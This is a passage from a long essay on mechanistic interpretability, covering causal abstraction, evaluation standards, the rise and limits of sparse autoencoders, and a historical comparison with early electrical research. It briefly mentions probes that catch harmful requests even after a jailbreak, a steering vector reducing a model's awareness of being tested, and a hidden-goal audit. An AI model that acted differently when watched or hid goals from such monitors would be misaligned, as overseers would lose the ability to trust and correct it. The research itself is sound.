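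If parameter decomposition works, two teams can settle whether something is a component by deleting weights and looking at the output, which dictionaries don't allow. That would be enough to divide much of the work of finding and labelling parts. But the theory and the practice use different units. In theory a component may span several layers, but the method first produces smaller pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group these pieces into full components but rarely used it, because the pieces usually made sense by themselves.

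### When an algorithm explains a network

Researchers can label a network's parts without knowing what algorithm the parts carry out. *Causal abstraction*, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, is the most precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Under this account, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching.

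Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and somebody proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. They think that the first two of the three neurons in the middle layer hold S. To test this, they run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, which gives 6, and on 10 + 20 + 30, which gives 60. In the algorithm, replacing the first run's S with the second run's S changes the answer to

30 + 3 = 33.

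The researchers repeat the first run in the network, but replace the activations of the first two neurons with those from the second run. If the network also returns 33, the proposal passes one test. If it returns 6, those neurons seem to play no part in the sum, and if it returns 60, they seem to carry c as well. The researchers then try many other pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

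This procedure requires little agreement about features, because a variable can be in any set of activations. Teams can also divide the work easily, with one proposing algorithms, another searching for the variables, and another running the swaps. Olah hoped that careful work at this small scale would give interpretability an "epistemic foundation", a level at which people can "truly determine whether statements are true". Researchers could then work with larger structures and check the small scale whenever they disagreed, as programmers can check machine instructions.

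### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

More than one explanation can pass the interchange tests. Suppose the three neurons in the middle layer hold a, b and c, and the next layer adds them all at once. The proposal that the network adds a and b first will pass every test, because copying two neurons copies their sum. The proposal that it adds b and c first will pass for the same reason. If the researchers copy the last two neurons, that algorithm predicts 1 + 50 = 51, and the network returns 51. The two proposals contradict each other about the order of the steps, and both are wrong, but more swaps of this kind can't reveal the error.

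Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in networks that compute logical functions and are small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. An algorithm could also match more than one part of the same network.

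Researchers have also arrived at conflicting explanations without looking for them. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed are inconsistent with each other.

The comparison with organs and cells helps when two explanations describe a network at different levels, since both can be true, but not when they disagree about the same steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for more than matching outputs. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if the values it predicts at each stage closely match the network's activations at each layer. This stricter test catches both mistakes in the adding network. For example, if the network added a and b first, it would hold their sum somewhere, but the middle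 layer only holds the two numbers separately. In a real network, the values may be in superposition, so researchers first have to decide how to read the activations, which brings back the disagreement about features.

Non-uniqueness matters less to someone who only wants to control a model, because two explanations are equally useful if they make the same predictions about every change that person might make. When work is divided among teams, non-uniqueness matters a great deal, because a team that builds on one explanation can't use the results of a team that builds on its rival.

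### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation by four conditions. It must be about the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false. The steering vector that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested would probably not qualify, since it changed the model's behaviour but did not show the chain of causes behind it. Researchers who like such results may reject the definition for this reason, or accept it and say they are doing something else.

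Ayonrinde and Jaburi pair the definition with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if this conjecture is false. Researchers can share the assumption without having evidence for it.

For choosing between explanations that meet all four conditions, *Evaluating Explanations* offers a list of virtues. Five of them come from Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Another comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score,

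hv = log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. For instance, suppose the claim that a neuron detects curves has a log accuracy of −40 and a complexity of 20, for a score of −60. Somebody notices that the neuron ignores bananas and adds an exception for them. If this raises the log accuracy to −38 but the complexity to 30, the score falls to −68, and the exception wasn't worth adding.

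The formula makes it harder to rescue a failing explanation by adding exceptions, but its result depends on how one measures complexity. *Evaluating Explanations* lists three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 entries and uses 20 to describe a typical activation, while another has 16,000 entries and uses 10. The second uses fewer entries per activation but is sixteen times as large. Simplicity seems to be a value that scientists share but apply differently.

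Ayonrinde and Jaburi used their list of virtues to compare clustering, SAEs, circuit analysis and compact proofs (short proofs about a network's performance, based on an explanation of the network). They thought compact proofs were the most promising. They also found that current methods often neglect simplicity and the ability to explain many observations at once, which at least gives newcomers definite problems to work on.

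Williams and colleagues conclude from gaps of this kind that interpretability needs philosophers as permanent partners. Causal abstraction is a fair example, since it drew partly on philosophical work on causation. Deception detection is another. A probe trained on a model's false statements may detect only falsehoods, and lying usually involves more than saying something false. Researchers have to decide what else lying involves, and whether models have the mental states it requires, before they can say what such a probe has found. Philosophers could do much of this work alongside the experiments, so the need for it is a weak reason to pause the field's growth until the work is finished.

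### How to judge a result

In 2020, *Zoom In* described two common ways to evaluate interpretability research and added a third. People with a background in deep learning wanted a benchmark that scores methods, while people who study how humans use computers wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed to study networks as biologists study organisms, by making claims about a particular network and trying to prove them false. A claim about a small circuit suits this approach because it implies what will happen when somebody edits the weights. The drawback is that we can learn little about the behaviour of the whole model from a true claim about a few neurons.

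All three approaches are still in use, and each tends to reward different work. An explanation that people find convincing may score well in a user study even though it misdescribes the network, while a correct account of a circuit may cover too little of the model to help anyone use it.

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend results that have no score. They think people trained in mature sciences trust numbers too readily, because researchers in those sciences have already worked out which numbers are meaningful. They have seen papers define a metric, claim that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it carefully, even though the claim was the weak point. Summary statistics also misled them in one of their own studies of dictionary learning, where a new technique looked promising until they examined the features.

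Olah and Jermyn's main example is the microscope. When Robert Hooke published his drawings of cells in the seventeenth century, he had no error bars and didn't need any, because the pattern was too complex to be a flaw in the lens and too orderly to be noise. Olah and Jermyn call this the *signal of structure*, and they see it in the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. They argue that measurement can come later, because "once you recognize cells, you can count them". They add that a single number is useful for choosing between two known hypotheses but helps little when you don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who tried to explain why the sun shines would have missed nuclear physics.

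They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself in this way. In some beautifully structured saliency maps, most of the structure comes from the photograph rather than the network. The signal of structure also shows only that there is something to explain, so two people can agree that the pattern in the curve detectors' weights is real and still disagree about what it means. A standard like this probably works best in a small group whose members have learned to see the same things, and it would be hard to teach to several hundred newcomers at once.

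Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want stricter standards. They ask whether a method produces claims that someone could prove false, whether the findings hold up when conditions change, and whether the claims predict failures nobody has seen yet. They illustrate the second requirement with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates on these sentences might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might detect men, which wouldn't. No sentence like those in the training data can settle the matter, so researchers have to test sentences in which the two come apart. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods:

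| Method | Can be proved false | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which reach their answers through concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Reading attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement, and five of the twelve are "maybe", so another group might well fill in the table differently. Still, the table suggests that the probe, the oldest and simplest tool that works on a model's internals, has the best record for reproducibility.

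The most detailed proposal for common standards comes from Barez and colleagues. It shares an author with Lee and colleagues' paper, so the two are not evidence that independent groups are converging. Barez and colleagues complain that papers report hand-picked successes, leave out simple baselines, and score methods in ways that can't be compared. They want every method judged on five things: whether it attributes the behaviour to the right parts of the network, how much of the behaviour those parts account for, whether the findings survive a change of random seed or wording, whether the parts cause the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people.

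They give formulas for each. For causes, they define

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

where "without the circuit" means that researchers have replaced its activations with neutral ones. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, 45% without the circuit, and 81% with nothing but the circuit. The sufficiency is 0.9, so it looks as if the researchers have found nearly the whole mechanism. But the necessity is only 0.5, which means the rest of the network can still produce half of the performance. A team that reported just the first number would give a misleading picture without saying anything false. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to repeat both tests with random parts of the same size, since removing a large enough piece of any network will do damage.

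The field has several benchmarks that cover parts of this programme. MIB tests whether methods can find circuits and the variables of an algorithm, RAVEL tests whether they can locate a given concept, AxBench tests whether they can steer a model towards one, and SAEBench evaluates only SAEs. A good result on one implies little about the others, because a method might steer a model well without locating anything precisely.

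Barez and colleagues accept that their pass marks are somewhat arbitrary and that testing everything would be expensive, especially with human subjects. They offer the framework as a starting point. Its main advantage is that researchers can adopt it without agreeing on what a feature is. It will not settle every dispute, because incompatible explanations can score equally well. And if Olah and Jermyn are right, a young field that rewards only scores may lose the observations needed to develop better ones. Most of these researchers agree that an explanation should hold up when someone intervenes on the network, but they agree much less on how strong the effect must be or what else to require.

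### Solved problems to copy

Kuhn thought that scientists learn mainly from solved problems, so a field might manage with good exemplars while its definitions remained unsettled. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are close to being such an exemplar. To show that these neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate them strongly and looked at the photographs that did the same. They also drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated a picture until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They then used the weights to work out how earlier neurons build the detector and to check that later neurons use it for things like circles, and they rebuilt it by hand.

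All seven steps can be applied to features other than curves. With some changes, Olah and colleagues used them on neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture. For a neuron that detects dog heads, they suggested using a 3D model to produce heads at different angles, though they warned that some of the steps take much more effort for such abstract features. Reusing the steps this way resembles Kuhn's story about the pendulum, but the resemblance weakened when the field moved on to language models. Olah wrote in 2023 that superposition had made it much harder to find similar structure in those models.

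The 2024 post that scored the field's candidate paradigms out of five reached similar conclusions. The mathematical description of the transformer ranked first, although it lost half a point for evidence because it misdescribed what the simplest transformers compute and left out a step that affects the model's confidence. The superposition hypothesis scored 3 for evidence, 4 for generality and 5 for how easily others can build on it. Its evidence score was lower because neurons with several meanings have been observed, but superposition is only one theory of why they exist. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions, scored 2 for both generality and how easily others can build on it. According to the post, this hypothesis mostly explains results after the fact, because researchers who fail to find a direction can always blame the data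 or the model.

These scores are one person's opinion, in a post its author called rough, but they fit later events fairly well. People built a great deal on superposition, which fits its score of 5, and the weaker evidence for it became a problem when SAEs disappointed some users. One of the post's objections to linear representation was that some features lie on circles, and researchers still lack a good account of those features.

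The mathematical description has held up best. Its main weakness in 2024 was that it left researchers with enormous matrices they had no way to interpret. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to break up those matrices. When Bushnaq and colleagues analysed attention layers in 2026, they rejected the attention head as the basic unit but kept the older description's division of attention into a part that determines which positions the model reads from and a part that determines what it copies from them. Someone who learned that division in 2021 could follow their analysis without first deciding what a feature is.

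## What happened when many researchers took up sparse autoencoders

After 2022, mechanistic interpretability grew from a small community into a field of hundreds of people, and many of them took up the same method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when many people join interpretability at once and share a way of working, although nobody planned it as an experiment and it has no control group.

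### How fast the field grew

The best count of papers comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which used keywords to sort 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by topic. The conferences also grew quickly, so the last column of the table gives the field's share of all papers.

| Year | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | All papers | Per thousand |
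|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 5.1 |

The number of conference papers on mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold in two years, while papers on language models, which most of the field now studies, roughly quadrupled, from 944 to 3,720. The field was still small compared with research on diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which accounted for 2,101 papers at the same conferences in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban think mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Their forecast deserves some caution, because only 27% of the topics their method would have flagged in 2022 later tripled.

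Other counts depend heavily on how the field is defined. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a database for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Mechanist* (2026), a project that uses AI to look for mechanisms in neural networks, used a broad definition and assembled about 13,000 studies. In the narrow counts, the field more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

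Interpretability researchers also began to meet regularly, with a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024 and another at NeurIPS in 2025 that drew more than 600 people. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno then proposed a third, whose programme included the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Newcomers could learn from the ARENA tutorials or Neel Nanda's guides. Some went through MATS, a mentoring programme that, according to Wiblin, can take people from no experience to a conference paper in a few months.

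### Why people joined

Interpretability is easy to start working on. Nanda told Wiblin that beginners need less computing power than in most machine learning research, and that the field has better teaching materials than newer areas of AI safety. He also thought many technical people found the idea of understanding an alien mind irresistible. Small experiments give quick feedback, which is missing from much alignment research. Some alignment researchers see this as a drawback, since people may choose the field because progress is easy to see rather than because the problem matters most.

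In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for more researchers to join the field. He worried that extremely capable AI systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before anyone could inspect them properly. He called it an ideal time to join because recent work on circuits had "opened up many directions in parallel". He said academics and independent researchers could do much of the work without huge computing resources. He especially wanted neuroscientists, who can collect data from artificial networks far more easily than from brains. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

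Amodei did not ask researchers to agree on anything first. He had reasons to be optimistic in public, since he was hiring for Anthropic and hoped interpretability would give the company a commercial advantage. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

### From toy models to production models

The rise of SAEs began with the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. If networks stored features in superposition, researchers needed a way to separate them. In 2023, Anthropic and a group led by Hoagy Cunningham, working in parallel, trained SAEs on small language models and found that the dictionary entries were easier to interpret than single neurons. Amodei's examples of what such entries can pick out include "genres of music that express discontent".

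In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found over 30 million features. Nobody could read through that many, so the researchers had an AI system label them. They also amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be 3%.

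Other large companies did similar work. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and in April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that its two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and to scale them to larger models. Within about two years, a hypothesis tested on toy networks had become a research programme at three leading AI companies.

### Repairing the autoencoder

The first SAEs had known faults. The one that attracted most attention was shrinkage. Barez and colleagues describe four designs that address it or improve on earlier repairs:

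- A *gated* SAE makes two calculations for each entry. One decides whether the entry is active and the other decides how strongly, so the pressure to keep most entries silent no longer weakens the active ones.
- A *JumpReLU* SAE learns a threshold for each entry. It sets any strength below the threshold to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged.
- A *TopK* SAE drops the penalty altogether. It keeps the k strongest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero.
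- A *BatchTopK* SAE applies the limit to a batch of inputs taken together.

A small example shows the motivation for BatchTopK. Suppose an SAE has a budget of two entries per input. Its three strongest entries have strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on a simple text, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a complicated one. TopK keeps two entries for each text, so it keeps a useless 0.1 from the simple text and discards the 0.6 from the complicated one. BatchTopK gives the two texts a joint budget of four, so it keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

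Researchers worked on other faults in the same way. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the entries may be "dead", meaning they almost never activate. One remedy is to restart the dead entries during training, using the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. Another fault, absorption, is harder to repair. An entry for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate entry for "short" activates instead. Anyone who relied on the first entry to find words that start with S would miss some.

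Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) closely resembled what Kuhn called puzzle-solving. Each group started from another group's design, picked a specific fault, and reported its improvement using a measure the others accepted, which was how accurately the SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active entries. When an SAE gave poor results, researchers usually blamed the training recipe rather than doubting that a good dictionary existed. Many people could therefore work at once and build on designs that were only months old.

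Nanda's team later complained that it was unclear what progress on this score meant. Barez and colleagues write that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful, and that researchers proposed new designs faster than anyone could study and replicate the old ones. Researchers comparing designs rarely checked whether the difference between two designs was larger than the variation between training runs of the same design.

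An experiment on artificial data shows that an SAE can miss most features without this showing in the score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers generated activations from 128 known features and tested how many SAEs could recover. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 entries per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. The researchers' own design recovered all of them when it correctly assumed how often features occur, but only 3.9% when it assumed wrongly. In a real language model, nobody knows the right number of entries or how often each feature occurs.

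### Dictionaries that anyone could use

Joining the research became much easier once people no longer had to train their own SAEs. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and later another set for Gemma 3. A different group published Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can look up a feature and see which texts activate it. Open code libraries such as TransformerLens and SAELens handle the routine work of recording activations and running SAEs on them, and SAEBench scores different SAE designs on the same tests.

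As a result, researchers could divide the work. Companies with large computers could train the dictionaries, a student with one graphics card could investigate the entries, and someone else could test whether the student's labels were right. This had rarely been possible before. Early interpretability groups often had to choose a network, build their tools and interpret the results by themselves.

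The convenience also narrowed what people studied. Barez and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on SAE designs comes from Llama and Gemma models, and that nobody has shown it holds for other families. We may learn a great deal about Gemma 2 from a hundred papers on it, but much less about language models in general.

### Tests against simpler methods

Free dictionaries made SAEs easy to use and to test. In the best-known test, SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also concluded that probes are "really good and cheap". Wiblin reports a related result in which probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when a jailbreak had got past the model's usual refusals. A company can afford to run a probe on every prompt, whereas monitoring with a second language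 model might cost a hundred times as much.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collecting 113 datasets in which a classifier must answer a yes-or-no question about a text. They expected SAEs to help most where ordinary probes do poorly: when examples are scarce, one answer is much rarer than the other, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data.

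SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary methods in any of the conditions tested. SAEs at first seemed good at some other tasks, such as spotting mislabelled data or finding misleading correlations, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results without them. They had published a more hopeful post a few months earlier, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they described the new results as "substantially more negative".

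The choice of comparison explains part of the change. An SAE classifier can combine the entries that activate on any token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so a probe that uses only the last token is at a disadvantage. When the researchers let the ordinary probe combine information from the whole text, most of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that other studies still report good results for SAE classifiers, often against a probe that uses only the last token. They don't think the choice of probe accounts for every disagreement, because the studies also used different models and data.

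SAEs have also done badly at steering. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways to make Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked best, followed by retraining the model, and SAEs were not competitive. A newer benchmark, CLaS-Bench, tests ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Its score combines whether the answer is in the right language and whether it is relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a vector computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while a similar vector computed from SAE entries scored 42.3. The two vectors acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

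Even successful steering is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can change a model's answer through a route the model never normally uses. Suppose one neuron is at 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, but no later layer reads it. A second neuron is always at 0, though a later layer would lean towards "cat" if it rose. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 0) for a dog. A researcher suspects that the direction halfway between the two neurons represents cats, and copies the cat's value along that direction into the run with the dog. The dog's activations become

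(0.5, 0.5)

and the model leans towards "cat", because the second neuron has risen for the first time. The test seems to confirm the researcher's guess, but the model was telling cats from dogs in some other way. Likewise, the obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge shows that people can control Claude with that entry. It takes further evidence to show that Claude uses the same direction when it thinks about bridges on its own.

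### Dictionaries that disagree

All these tests measure how useful SAEs are. Other tests check whether an SAE finds something that was already in the network. If it does, two SAEs trained on the same model should find roughly the same things.

SAE training starts from random numbers, which are set by a number called the seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that were identical except for the seed. When they did this with a large SAE for Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their entries. Barez and colleagues put the usual overlap at under half. Common and clear entries tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot, but the broad groups that entries fall into may be more stable.

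This affects whether different teams' results add up. Suppose two teams each train an SAE and label 10,000 entries, of which 30% match. They have 3,000 labels that they can check against each other and 14,000 that appear in only one dictionary. A third team would add thousands more. If all three teams use Gemma Scope, the problem is hidden because everyone refers to the same entries, but those entries would still have been somewhat different if Google DeepMind had used another seed.

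Dictionary size causes a similar problem. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would find a complete list of basic features. Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Adding some entries from a large dictionary to a small one improved the small one's reconstructions, so the small dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions in a large dictionary and found that many of its entries were made of simpler parts. The entry for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

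Splitting a dictionary entry can be useful. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for "bank" that splits into investment banks and river banks, which most people would call an improvement. A split is less useful if it produces entries that only detect the word "bank", whatever the context. The SAE's training objective doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so someone has to decide which dictionary suits the purpose.

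Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and in several settings the entries scored about as well for interpretability as entries from trained models. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so an SAE can probably find entries for words and phrases in it. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that such scores do not necessarily distinguish what a model has learned from structure that was there without training. By 2026 researchers were examining the benchmarks themselves, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

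None of this disproves the superposition hypothesis, but the success of SAEs doesn't prove it either. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Neurons can also end up with several meanings even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features.

### What came out of it

The strongest defence of the years spent on SAEs is what researchers built next. An ordinary SAE lets researchers describe the activations before and after a step in the network, while a transcoder lets them study the step itself. In 2025 Anthropic developed transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers, and used them to trace how one feature leads to another, a method it called circuit tracing.

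In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Circuit tracing also showed that a model plans ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry and uses some of the same concepts across languages. These results show much more about how a model reaches an answer than a list of features does. But Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

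Several groups have trained SAEs successfully on different models, and in August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint effort to replicate and extend circuit tracing on open models. This is good evidence that the methods work outside the company that invented them, but weaker evidence that a particular finding holds for more than one model. Barez and colleagues think that different models tend to develop similar algorithms and patterns of computation, but find less support for the stronger claim that the models' internal representations converge.

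Replication has also corrected some well-known results. In one study, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even gave train directions to Rome. When later researchers mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. Nanda told Wiblin that the edit had probably drowned out the old fact without removing it. One of Nanda's own papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he said of the last, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure."

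By late 2026 researchers have a clearer idea of what SAEs are good for. Barez and colleagues recommend them for exploring what a model represents when people have no particular concept in mind. For a concept they can already name, a probe or another method that learns from labelled examples is usually better. This fits the result of the contest to find a model's hidden goal, where teams with SAEs won because nobody could train a probe for a goal they hadn't guessed. To find out how two models differ, researchers can train a *crosscoder*, which builds a single dictionary for both.

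Researchers have also applied SAEs to more tasks outside safety. One system uses an SAE to remove information about which language a text is in from a search engine's representation of it, so that a query in one language can find documents in another. On CLaS-Bench, researchers score higher by strengthening the same kind of information. Lamsiyah and colleagues use these two examples to explain why studies disagree about whether SAEs are useful, since information that helps with one task interferes with the other.

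Some proposed successors keep the dictionary but change how researchers compute it. An SAE's encoder estimates the strengths for an input in a single step, which is fast but imprecise. Sparse coding, an older technique, searches for the best strengths for each input separately. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a return to sparse coding to find concepts more consistently. Other proposals retrain the language model around its dictionary so that every activation has only one description. Parameter decomposition departs further from SAEs by splitting up the model's weights.

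### Whether the shared method helped

Most of the growth came after the SAE papers of 2023, and interpretability grew about twice as fast as research on language models. The shared method may have caused this, but the tutorials, the low cost and growing worry about AI could have produced the same growth. The figures for 2025 don't show that the field kept growing after its main method disappointed people, because NeurIPS was the only one of the five conferences with a submission deadline after Google DeepMind's announcement in March. Counts for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

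Growth probably exposed the faults quickly. The results that persuaded Google DeepMind to change course came about a year and a half after the first SAE papers. By comparison, about seven years passed between the discovery of neurons with several meanings in artificial networks, which Sharkey and colleagues trace back to 2015, and *Toy Models of Superposition*. The tests also relied on dictionaries and code that other people had published. This roughly fits Kuhn's view that anomalies stand out most to people who know exactly what they should find.

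It's less clear that finding the faults required many researchers. Nanda is an author of the work on harmful intent, the study of 113 datasets and the paper that decomposed "Einstein", and his team also published Gemma Scope. A few people who knew the method well produced much of the evidence that hurt its reputation. *AxBench* and the work on seeds came from other groups, so the criticism probably doesn't reflect one team's tastes. But a field a quarter of the size might have run all the same tests.

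On the harshest reading, hundreds of people spent years working from an assumption nobody had checked. Linear probes were a standard tool well before 2023 and took very little compute to train, so someone could have compared them with SAEs at the start. SAE researchers have a partial excuse, because early SAEs had obvious faults and their supporters would have blamed any bad result on shrinkage. Barez and colleagues still warn that a comparison with the original design partly measures shrinkage rather than dictionary quality. But fixes were available during 2024, and the excuse is much weaker after that.

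The evidence rules out the extreme version of this reading, in which a field with a shared method never questions it. It can't show whether a smaller or more divided field would have questioned the method sooner. It also counts against the view that a shared method and a shared score are enough. SAE researchers had both, plus plenty of people and money, and SAEs still did worse than simpler tools on most of the tasks that others set.

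Researchers did not agree on what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was supposed to achieve. A feature for positive sentiment may predict the tone of new texts, change the tone of a model's answers when someone amplifies it, or take part in the model's own judgement of tone. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that these claims need different evidence, and that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of how it works is wrong. Researchers who trained SAEs in exactly the same way could therefore disagree about whether a given SAE had succeeded.

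Researchers improved the method by building on earlier work. JumpReLU built on gated SAEs, BatchTopK on TopK, and circuit tracing on transcoders. Knowledge about the models accumulated less well. Anyone who uses Gemma Scope can reuse another researcher's label for one of its entries, but someone with a dictionary trained from another seed has to find a matching entry first, and more often than not there isn't one.

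## How other young fields grew

The rise of sparse autoencoders is only one example, and the histories of older fields provide a few more. In eighteenth-century electrical research, bacterial virus research, speech recognition and neuroscience, researchers agreed on something before their numbers grew, but what they agreed on differed greatly from field to field.

### Electricity

Kuhn used electricity to show how a field gets its first paradigm. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book, he wrote that in the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group treated attraction and charging by rubbing as the basic facts. It explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had demonstrated in 1729. Another group thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic,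 but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

However, the groups rubbed the same kinds of glass tube, and most of them read one another's work. Gray published in London in 1730, and by 1733 Charles Dufay had taken up his results in Paris, tested a long list of substances, and concluded that there were two kinds of electricity.

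The most important result came in 1745 and early 1746, when Ewald von Kleist in Pomerania and Pieter van Musschenbroek in Leyden independently made what is now called the Leyden jar, a glass bottle of water with a wire dipping into it. The experimenter held the bottle in one hand, charged the wire, touched it with the other hand, and got a terrible shock. Musschenbroek wrote that he thought he "was done for". At first Kleist's correspondents could not reproduce the effect, according to the University of Flensburg's *Leyden Jars*. The hand around the bottle acted as an outer coating, but nobody yet had reason to think the hand was important.

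The leading theory of the day came from the abbé Jean-Antoine Nollet, who explained attraction and repulsion by two opposing streams of fluid that flow into and out of a charged body. It could not explain the jar. Benjamin Franklin could. In 1747 he proposed that there is one electrical fluid, that every body normally has its share, and that charging only moves fluid from one place to another. If the water inside the jar gains an amount q, the outside of the glass must lose the same amount, so the change in the whole jar is

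q + (−q) = 0.

The glass keeps the surplus and the shortage apart until somebody touches the wire, and then the fluid rushes back to the outside through that person's body. This also explains why the hand matters, since without it the fluid outside has nowhere to go and very little can collect inside.

Kuhn thought that Franklin's theory did for all electricians what a school's theory does for its own members, by telling them which experiments were worth doing. Some time between 1740 and 1780 they began to take the foundations for granted. They built much more sensitive detectors and learned to measure charge. In 1785 Charles-Augustin Coulomb used a balance that measured the twist of a fine thread to show that the force between two charges falls with the square of the distance between them:

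F = k · q₁q₂ / r².

Kuhn pointed out that before Coulomb, people who measured electrical forces with ordinary balances found no simple regularity. Coulomb built an apparatus for small, separate charges because he already believed that each particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

A footnote in the chapter describes a case similar to interpretability's problem of rival explanations that pass the same tests. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed a two-fluid version of Franklin's theory, and electricians disagreed for many years about whether there was one fluid or two. But they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the versions apart, and both sides went on using the same results. The disagreement didn't slow their work, because both versions gave the same predictions for everything anyone was measuring.

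### What later historians changed

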